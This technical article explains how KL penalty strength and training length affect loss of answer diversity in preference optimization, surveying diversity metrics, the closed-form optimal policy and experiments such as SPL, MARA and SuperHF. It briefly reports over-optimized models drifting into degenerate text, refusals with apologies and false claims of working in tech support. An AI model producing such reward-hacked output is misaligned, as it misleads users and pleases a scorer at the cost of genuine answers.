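# How KL penalty strength and training length affect diversity loss in preference optimization

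## Preference optimization, the KL penalty and how diversity is measured

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training. Developers take a model that can already answer questions and train it on judgments about which of two answers is better, so that it gives more of the answers that people, or another model acting as judge, prefer. ChatGPT and Claude both went through this kind of training. It tends to make answers better but also more alike. If a user asks the trained model the same question sixteen times, the answers will usually resemble one another more than the earlier version's would have. This matters much more to someone who wants story ideas or many attempts at a hard problem than to someone who wants one good summary.

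Developers can try to reduce diversity loss by penalizing the model for departing from its starting point or by training for a shorter time. How much diversity either choice preserves has to be tested empirically, which is difficult partly because researchers measure diversity in at least seven ways that do not always give consistent results.

### From demonstrations to preferences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far, and writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Pretraining on web text sets the initial probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the probability of good answers that developers have collected for a set of prompts. For example, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) taught models to summarize by training them on about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries (*Understanding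 the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*).

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so preference data is collected by showing an annotator two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Kirk and colleagues used about 64,000 such comparisons of summaries, taken from an earlier project, for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older of the two main procedures. RLHF uses a reward model, which is a copy of the language model with a new output layer that gives a single number instead of token probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model until the difference between its scores for two answers predicts which one the annotator preferred. The fine-tuned model then becomes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy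 optimization (PPO) changes the policy's parameters a little at a time to make high-scoring answers more probable. Each PPO step in these runs used 256 new summaries and made four passes of updates over them. The runs lasted 750 steps, for a total of 192,000 summaries.

The reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will drift towards text that scores well but reads badly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, switches of language and excessive special characters as symptoms. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the supervised model, as a reference policy and penalize the policy being trained for moving away from it.

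### The penalized objective

With the penalty in place, training seeks the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy writes to it, and r(x, y) the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and answers, and applies to the penalty too, prompt by prompt. π_ref is the reference policy. The KL coefficient β sets the price of departure, so a larger β holds the policy closer to where it started. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

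KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ_y π(y | x) · ln[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At β = 0.05, the value in Kirk and colleagues' main runs, the move raises the training objective if it adds more than about 0.018 to the average reward. Real prompts have far too many possible answers to compute this sum, so developers estimate it by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the difference between each answer's log-probability under the policy and under the reference.

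Because of the order of the two policies inside the KL term (reverse KL), the penalty is heavy when the policy favours an answer that the reference policy rarely gives, and comparatively light when the policy stops giving an answer that the reference policy gave often. Lambert describes this as the most popular form of the penalty in RLHF as of 2026.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reward model and with sampling during training. It works on the preference pairs themselves, with a loss for each pair of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

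loss = −ln σ( β ln[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β ln[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each logarithm measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference policy, and the loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. β still controls how far the policy moves, even though the loss has no explicit KL term. For σ to reach 0.9 on a pair, the preferred answer must gain about 22 nats on the rejected one if β is 0.1, but about 4.4 nats if β is 0.5.

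Developers choose β and plan the number of optimization steps and rounds before training starts. A round is one cycle of sampling from the current model, labelling the samples and training on them. KL distance, the divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy, depends on those choices and on many other factors, such as the learning rate and the data. Two runs with the same β can end at quite different KL distances if one lasts four times as long. KL distance also does not measure diversity. In the example above, the policy became more predictable as it moved away from the reference, but a policy that went from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 would have moved farther, 0.51 nats, and become more varied.

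### Putting a number on variety

Per-input diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, and across-input diversity is how much its answers to different prompts differ. A model that writes sixteen near-identical poems in response to one prompt about the sea has low per-input diversity. If its poems about the sea, a railway and a loaf of bread all take the same form, four rhyming stanzas, its across-input diversity is low as well.

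Counting words is the cheapest approach. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct-n score divides the number of different n-grams in the set by the total number. Long answers do badly on it, since every further word adds to the total but only a new word adds to the count of different ones. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the total with the number of different words that C random draws from a vocabulary of V words would produce on average:

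EAD = N / ( V · [ 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C ] )

N is the number of different words that occur, and EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct. With the vocabulary of 30,522 tokens that Liu and colleagues used in their tests, the divisor is 12.0 for a set of 12 tokens and about 7,040 for a set of 8,000, so the correction barely changes the score for short answers. It also assumes that all words are equally likely, which is not true of real text, and on Twitter text the adjusted score still fell with length. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced another lexical measure, self-BLEU. It scores each answer with BLEU, a measure of n-gram overlap from machine translation, using the remaining answers as reference texts, and then averages the scores. A high self-BLEU means low diversity.

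None of these counts measures meaning. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, measure diversity of meaning with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A contradiction counts +1, an entailment −1 and a neutral pair 0, and the sum over all ordered pairs is the NLI diversity of the set.

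A small example shows how much the two kinds of measure can differ. Someone asks whether a new film is good. Set A consists of "Yes, go see it", "Definitely worth your time" and "I would recommend watching". Set B consists of "The film is great", "The film is terrible" and "The film is average". Each set has twelve words and six ordered pairs of answers, but the answers in A all imply one another, while those in B contradict one another.

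| | Different words | EAD (single words) | NLI diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | −6 |
| Set B | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | +6 |

Set A is twice as diverse on the lexical measure (EAD) but has the lowest possible diversity on the semantic one (NLI). The NLI column assumes a classifier that labels the pairs as a careful reader would. Set A would also be more diverse by Self-BLEU, since its answers share no words.

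The most common semantic measure uses sentence embeddings. A neural network turns each answer into a vector, and the diversity of the set is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applied this measure and EAD to successive training stages of Olmo 3, an open family of models. On prompts for short stories, EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Much as in the film example, the stories became more alike even as their wording became more varied, so measuring only n-grams would have suggested that diversity had increased.

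The right measure depends on what a study means by variety, but there is evidence on what each measure responds to. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, ran two tests. In the first, a model wrote sets of answers at different temperatures, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. In the second, crowdworkers wrote five answers with different content, then picked one and rephrased it five times, so both sets varied in wording but only the first varied in content. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with temperature and with the intended level of content diversity, all for replies to Reddit comments. The NLI figures come from Stasaski and Hearst, who used the same data.

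| Measure | Temperature test | Content test |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence-embedding distance | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NLI diversity | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

N-gram counts track temperature best and content worst, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes form. The differences between embeddings, NLI and human raters on content are too small to be significant in this task, although humans were more clearly ahead when the task was to finish a story. A language model can also rate diversity. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), such ratings reached 80.6% accuracy against expert annotators.

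Both semantic measures have gaps. Two answers on the same subject can be close in embedding space and still contradict each other. On a set of contested questions, the Olmo 3 reasoning model's answers had an embedding distance of only 0.09, yet their NLI score showed net contradiction. Karouzos and colleagues use an averaged version of the score, in which 0 means mutual entailment, 1 means neutrality and anything above 1 means contradiction. They could not tell whether the result reflected a real range of opinion or plain inconsistency, and an NLI score cannot be used to distinguish the two. NLI classifiers also learn from single sentences, so researchers have to split long answers into pieces before scoring them.

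An average over pairs has a further weakness, which is that it flattens out. If a large sample divides evenly among two wholly dissimilar kinds of answer, the average distance is 0.5; with four kinds it is 0.75, and with eight 0.875. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that would read 2, 4 and 8. It starts from the n-by-n table of similarities between answers, divides it by n, takes the eigenvalues λ of the result, and computes

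Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ ln λ )

The Vendi Score is the effective number of different answers, ranging from 1 when all n answers are identical to n when they have nothing in common. Any flaws in the chosen similarity function carry over to the score. The standard version gives little weight to rare answers, and variants in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) give them more. The score also doesn't measure quality, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a measure that does. The same advice applies to the other measures described so far. For example, a model that produced random words would score very well on EAD.

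Entropy, −Σ p ln p, requires only the model's probabilities, not a similarity function. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Token entropy applies the formula to the next token, and output entropy applies it to whole answers. Researchers can estimate either one with little compute during training, so studies that follow a run step by step often use them. But entropy treats "Yes, go see it" and "Definitely worth your time" as separate outcomes, so a model that always gives the same recommendation has high output entropy if it words it in many different ways. Output entropy also adds up over tokens, so it tends to be higher for longer answers.

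For tasks with a right answer, diversity can be measured indirectly with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves each of two problems on half its attempts has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@16 of practically 100%, while a model that always solves one and never the other has 50% on both. Karouzos and colleagues found a milder case on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the Olmo 3 reasoning model led the instruction-following one at a single attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but trailed it at sixteen (95.7% against 98.2%). However, pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers, because sixteen copies of one correct program get the same pass@16 as sixteen different correct programs.

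### Supervised and RLHF summarizers compared

Earlier work had reported that RLHF reduced diversity in particular settings, generally using only self-BLEU. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity with several metrics. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO. They sampled 16 summaries from each version for each of 500 posts at temperature 1, and scored the sets on EAD, embedding distance and NLI diversity. They used one summary per post for the across-input scores.

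After RLHF, per-input diversity was much lower on both EAD and embedding distance. Across-input diversity also fell, but only slightly. To test whether the reward model alone could explain the across-input drop, Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-16 sampling, which generates sixteen summaries with the supervised model and uses the reward model to select one. Those summaries were about as varied across posts as ordinary supervised ones, or more so, which suggests that the drop came from reinforcement learning and not just from the annotators' taste. NLI diversity barely differed between the models, which Kirk and colleagues took to mean that they were all similarly diverse in a logical sense.

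Their own results with OPT, an older model family that they trained at five sizes, make that last conclusion doubtful. These are the scores for the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters:

| | Supervised | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Per-input embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Per-input NLI diversity | 0.06 | −1.54 |
| Across-input EAD | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across-input embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.73 |
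| Across-input NLI diversity | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen copies of a single summary would have an EAD of about 0.06, so this model was writing nearly the same summary every time. NLI diversity collapsed along with the other two measures. Diversity across posts did not change at this size, but for the smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, it fell on all three measures (embedding distance, for example, went from 0.73 to 0.63). Only the per-input loss of diversity in wording and embeddings held across both model families and every size.

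This result does not obviously hold across tasks. Initial experiments on models that follow general instructions found no meaningful difference in diversity, and Kirk and colleagues concentrated on summarization because its results were the most compelling. They suspected that the instruction-following experiments found no difference because the diversity measures suit short texts and because RLHF answers are longer, which can distort the comparison. That is plausible, but the study leaves open how large the effect is in chat models.

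The main comparison, between the same model before and after preference optimization, also used a single penalty strength, β = 0.05, and a single training length of 750 steps. When Kirk and colleagues tried several values of β, a stronger penalty was associated with less per-input diversity, even though a larger β was the obvious remedy for the loss.

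## What the KL coefficient does to the best attainable policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution, a formula for the best policy at any value of the KL coefficient β. This formula is why a larger β looks like a remedy for lost diversity, but it can also be used to work out when a larger β will not help.

### The exact solution

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. Writing out the KL term and collecting everything under one sum turns the objective into

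J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) · ln[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The values of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimal policy. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to moving the policy towards a fixed target, π\*. DPO has the same optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

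Z cancels when one compares two answers:

ln[ π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) ] = ln[ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

At the optimum, the log-odds between two answers equal their log-odds under the reference plus the reward gap divided by β. When β is small, even a small reward gap can therefore make one answer far more probable than the other. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two answers that are equally probable under the reference and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the better answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Since only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

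### When 80% of raters prefer one answer

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the formula to disagreement among raters. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores A higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, the optimal policy favours A by odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. The table gives the optimal policy's probability of choosing A over B in this case and, by the same formula, for a population that splits 55 to 45.

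| β | 80% of raters prefer A | 55% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 73.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 88.1% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9999% | 98.2% |

The optimal policy reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the common range, where the policy's odds are the raters' odds raised to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.01, if raters split 51 to 49, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time.

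Sharpening can help when raters disagree because of noise. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of the datasets that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that may be noise. If so, favouring the majority answer reduces the effect of the noise, as a vote would. But the formula treats a minority answer the same way whether it comes from a careless rater or from one with a different opinion.

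*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the optimal policy gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference does, and draws the more reassuring conclusion that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability above zero can still be too small to matter in practice. In the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, answer B keeps a probability of about one in a million, so sixteen samples will almost certainly not include it.

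### Entropy and cross-entropy under one coefficient

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

−KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y) · ln π_ref(y)

H(π) is the output entropy, which measures spread. The second term measures closeness to the reference policy. It is the negative cross-entropy, the average log-probability that the reference gives to the trained policy's answers. Maximising this term alone would produce a policy that always gave the reference's single most probable answer. Because β multiplies both terms, raising it to get more spread also pulls the policy more strongly towards the reference's most probable answers.

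The KL coefficient β matters most when raters and the reference policy disagree. Suppose the reference gives A 95% of the time but 80% of raters prefer B. With a very large β, the optimal policy gives B about 5% of the time, as the reference does. B's share rises to 17% at β = 1, 50% at β = 0.47 and 98% at β = 0.2. Variety peaks at β = 0.47, so strengthening the penalty beyond that point reduces variety.

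GX-Chen and colleagues derive the general result that two answers are equally probable at the optimum when the gap in reward equals β times the gap in reference log-probability. In a simulation with one common good answer and one rarer, better one, they predicted that the policy's preference would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty went with less per-input diversity. This could in principle come from a range of β in which the optimal policy becomes less diverse as β increases. That trend could not continue indefinitely, because the optimal policy approaches the reference policy as β grows, and their reference policy was more diverse than their RLHF models.

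### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives each part of the penalty its own coefficient:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy. Setting α equal to β recovers the ordinary objective. The optimum is now proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α), so a larger α both flattens the reference distribution and weakens the effect of the reward. In the 80/20 example with a uniform reference, α = 1 restores the 80/20 split for any β.

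The SPL optimum is also the ordinary optimum at a higher temperature, α/β, applied to whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens each next-token distribution separately, which gives nonsensical tokens a further chance at every step of a long answer. A temperature on whole answers leaves their ranking unchanged. In practice, developers can train with SPL directly on preference pairs, using a modified DPO loss:

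loss = −ln σ( α ln[ π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ] − β ln[ π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

To test this, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a chat preference dataset for 5,000 steps with β = 0.1 and values of α/β from 1 to 11. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared SPL with DPO at raised token temperatures. SPL gave the better trade-off in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. When DPO also used sampling rules that discard improbable tokens, SPL gave the better trade-off in six of the nine. Quality declined at high α, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1.

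In a second experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a different Mistral model and measured its pass@128 on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and the harder MATH.

| Solved within 128 attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
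| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

Extra variety helped on hard problems but hurt on medium ones, where Slocum and colleagues found that plain DPO did best at every number of attempts. The gain on hard GSM8K problems was also sensitive to α. It was almost ten points at a ratio of 1.1, but at 1.2 SPL did worse than DPO.

Later tests found similar sensitivity. In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared SPL with ordinary penalized training on four chat models. On Qwen2.5-7B, SPL had a higher average diversity score than ordinary training (40.8 against 37.0). On Llama-3.1-8B, SPL scored lower on both diversity (37.2 against 38.0) and quality (6.71 against 7.80 on the MT-Bench chat benchmark).

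Pan and colleagues' method, QEMPO, reverses the roles of reward and entropy: it maximizes entropy while requiring the average reward to at least match that of the ordinary RLHF optimum. The solution is proportional to exp(λ · r(y)), where the size of λ depends on how strict the reward requirement is. The reference policy does not appear in it. QEMPO beat ordinary training on all four models, by 1.2 to 2.5 points in diversity and up to 0.24 points in quality.

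A variant, QEMPO-KL, adds a limit on KL distance. Its loss on preference pairs is algebraically identical to SPL's, and Pan and colleagues' main settings correspond to α = 0.014 and β = 0.01. QEMPO itself is SPL with β = 0. On Llama-3.1-8B, QEMPO-KL scores 39.7 for diversity and SPL scores 37.2. Because the two methods have the same objective, the difference must come from the coefficients or other details of the runs. Separate coefficients give developers more control, but these results don't identify a setting that works for every model.

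### Narrow targets under both directions of KL

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a policy can lose diversity by correctly optimizing its training objective. They identify two common situations in which the optimal policy gives some good answers very little probability.

One case is a weak penalty with unequal rewards, as in the 80/20 example. The other is equal rewards, which are normal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Two correct answers then get the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps their relative odds from the reference, whatever the value of β. If the reference gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy.

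Unequal rewards remove variety that the reference policy had, whereas equal rewards preserve its mix of correct answers, however lopsided. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero in the right-or-wrong case, the optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Since every correct answer becomes more probable, pass@k cannot fall at any k. Yet Dymetman cites several studies in which RLVR pushed pass@k at large k below the starting model's, a loss that the equal-reward optimum cannot explain.

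Many researchers instead blame the direction of the KL term. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, attributes lost diversity to reverse KL, arguing that minimizing it makes a policy settle on one peak of the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when the policy is too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A policy flexible enough to match both peaks can do so by minimizing KL in either direction.

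They also derive the optimal policy for a forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π). It is β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is above the highest reward and chosen so the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep the same relative odds as under the reference policy, and a small β again concentrates the policy on the highest-reward answers.

However, forward KL concentrates the policy far less than reverse KL does. In the 80/20 example at β = 0.1, this formula gives B a share of 3.5%, compared with one in a million under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, B still has about 0.4%. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that forward KL does not guarantee variety, but at common settings the direction of the KL penalty makes a large difference to the optimal policy. Consistent with this, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better scores in mathematical reasoning with reverse KL, and the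 suggested reason is that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Researchers have also tried other divergences in DPO.

GX-Chen and colleagues' fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards and leaves the penalty alone. It picks out the answers that score above a threshold and takes as an anchor, z, the one that the reference finds most probable. Every answer y above the threshold then receives the reward

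r(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) )

Good answers get a larger bonus if they are rarer under the reference. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so all answers above the threshold become equally probable.

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to output either 1 or 2, and both earned full reward. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, while many MARA runs produced both about equally often. The results on creative questions, with Qwen3-1.7B and a learned reward model, are less clear. The MARA runs used a modified version of RLOO, which, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

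| | Reward on test prompts | EAD | Embedding diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved reward and variety of wording, and the forward version also produced more distinct kinds of answer. Neither version recovered the embedding diversity lost in training. One likely reason is that MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, and many good texts can express the same idea. When the model was used to propose drug molecules, MARA found slightly more high-scoring ones than a strong baseline (6,834 against 6,569 on one task), but they were no more varied in overall structure.

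### The reward term as the cause

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue instead that maximizing expected reward causes the collapse and that the KL penalty "merely opposes" it.

Their argument concerns the path of training. Consider a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and climbs the gradient of expected reward in infinitely small steps. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i, and a_i its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. Then

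d/dt ln( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, so common outcomes gain faster than rare ones with the same advantage. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.2, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but their terms in the equation are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common answer's lead grows even though both earn the same reward.

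With a KL penalty, the effective reward of an outcome becomes r − β ln(p/π_ref), which falls as the outcome grows more common. The pressures on the policy balance when this quantity is the same for every outcome, which happens exactly at π\*. So for any β above zero, the policy has a resting point that keeps every answer the reference could give, though it may be very narrow. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far, for the penalized objective, when they conclude that collapse is inevitable and that regularization only delays or softens it.

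On whether the KL penalty causes diversity loss, Sinha and colleagues have the better case in one respect. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favours spreading probability over several answers, so removing it would not help. Slocum and colleagues do show that a single coefficient cannot preserve variety without also preserving the reference policy's preferences.

The growth equation also explains why some runs collapse onto the answer that the starting model favoured less, which the optimum cannot explain. In GX-Chen and colleagues' test with the numbers 1 and 2, the starting model favoured 1, so the optimal policy favours 1 by the same ratio at every β. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but some settled on 2. Those runs had not reached the optimum. They had amplified a chance imbalance in early sampling, as the equation would lead us to expect.

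Sinha and colleagues' correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This removes the advantage that common outcomes have, and without a KL penalty the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards. They applied the correction to GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the group's average. They estimated each outcome's probability from its share of the group. On HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid solutions, they measured the fraction of valid solutions that the trained model found. Both standard GRPO and the corrected version included a KL penalty.

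| | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but HypoSpace has a finite list of outcomes that a program can count. In open-ended writing, nearly every sampled answer is a new text, so each would have the same share of its group and the scaling would change nothing. Researchers would first have to sort answers into categories to use the method there.

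### From the optimum to a finite run

All the formulas for an optimum assume that the model can represent the target distribution and that training reaches it. Slocum and colleagues' example also assumes that the reward model matches the raters exactly. Dymetman shows how badly the first two assumptions can fail, using a model small enough to compute exactly. The model generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. But the model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot in general make the last token match the first.

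The filtered model for this task has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. As β fell, the trained policy moved away from it and towards sequences that are easy to get right. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them, and its entropy was 0.22 nats. The same small model could represent policies much closer to the filtered model, but they produced more wrong answers, which the objective penalizes above all when β is small. Dymetman also tried a larger model that could represent the filtered model exactly, but gradient ascent from the starting policy still collapsed when β was small.

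The optimal policy for a given β also depends on how accurate the reference model is. In the right-or-wrong case, an optimal policy that is correct 90% of the time requires a β of 0.228 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time, and 0.455 if it is correct half the time.

Training length does not appear in the formula, so a run of 100 steps and a run of 10,000 steps with the same β have the same optimum. The shorter run may barely have left the reference policy, so it can keep far more variety than the optimum would. In Dymetman's toy model, a long run can end up with less than the optimum. Repeated rounds do change the optimum if each round takes the last trained policy as its new reference, because the factor exp(r/β) then applies again.

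Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a practical run can stop far from the optimum. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with QEMPO for one pass through the data, at values of 1/λ from 0.001 to 0.01. In QEMPO's formula, which has no reference policy, 1/λ acts as β. Even at the largest of these values, the optimal policy would turn an 80/20 preference into odds of 4¹⁰⁰ to 1, making it almost deterministic. Yet the trained models' average diversity score was 41.8 at the smallest value and 43.6 at the largest, both slightly above the 41.3 measured before training.

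## Experiments that vary the KL coefficient in reinforcement learning

The optimal policy approaches the reference policy as β grows, so a strong enough penalty should preserve most of the reference's variety. Most experiments that vary β in reinforcement learning match this prediction. The sweep by Kirk and colleagues is an exception, and it covers a far wider range of β than the other PPO comparison described here.

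### Less variety under a stronger penalty

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts using PPO with KL coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. They list the other settings, including the number of steps (750), as fixed across runs. They used the same three diversity measures as in their main comparison.

Higher values of β gave summaries that were less varied, both for a single post and across posts, and generally worse. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with reference summaries, and the models' win rate tended to fall as β rose, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the training data. Kirk and colleagues concluded that adjusting β could not trade quality for diversity.

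The sweep's results appear only in bar charts without printed values, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The error bars on per-input diversity show variation between posts, so they don't show how much a repeated run would have differed.

### Two sweeps with the expected result

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, used a simpler training method than PPO. The language model writes a batch of answers to a prompt (16, for example), a reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on that answer by supervised learning, with a KL penalty added to the loss. These steps then repeat. They trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions, with penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.5 and five random seeds.

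They measured diversity by applying METEOR, a score from machine translation for how much two texts overlap, to pairs of answers to questions from the same dataset. The two answers generally respond to different questions, so this measures across-input diversity.

In one run without a KL penalty, the model earned the highest reward, but its answers became very similar to one another. Common symptoms among the collapsed models were apologies attached to refusals, claims to work in technical support at a large company, and platitudes at the end of answers. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the similarity of the answers stayed close to the original model's. Starting from an instruction-tuned model widened the range of coefficients that gave both high reward and varied answers.

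These results show that a KL penalty can preserve variety at a small cost in reward. However, the penalty in SuperHF is different from the one in PPO. Its loss is

loss = KL( p̃ ‖ π ) + β · KL( π_ref ‖ π )

where p̃ is the distribution of the selected answers. If p̃ is held fixed, the policy that minimizes this loss is a mixture:

π = ( p̃ + β · π_ref ) / ( 1 + β )

At β = 0.35, the reference makes up 0.35/1.35 of the mixture, or 26%. A policy that reached this minimum would give every answer at least about a quarter of its original probability, however poor its reward. PPO's optimum has no such floor, because an answer's probability falls exponentially with its reward gap divided by β. A coefficient of 0.35 therefore protects rare answers much more strongly in SuperHF than in PPO.

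Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran a closer counterpart to Kirk's experiment in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used PPO with the KL penalty in the reward and compared β = 0.05 with β = 0.075 on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They sampled ten answers per prompt and measured distinct n-grams, EAD, self-BLEU and embedding similarity. With the stronger penalty (0.075), diversity was higher and the reward model's score was lower.

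Sun and colleagues introduce this comparison by citing Kirk's paper as evidence that the KL penalty heavily influences the balance between diversity and alignment. Kirk's paper does report a trade-off between supervised and RLHF models, but not in its β sweep, where higher penalties made both diversity and quality worse.

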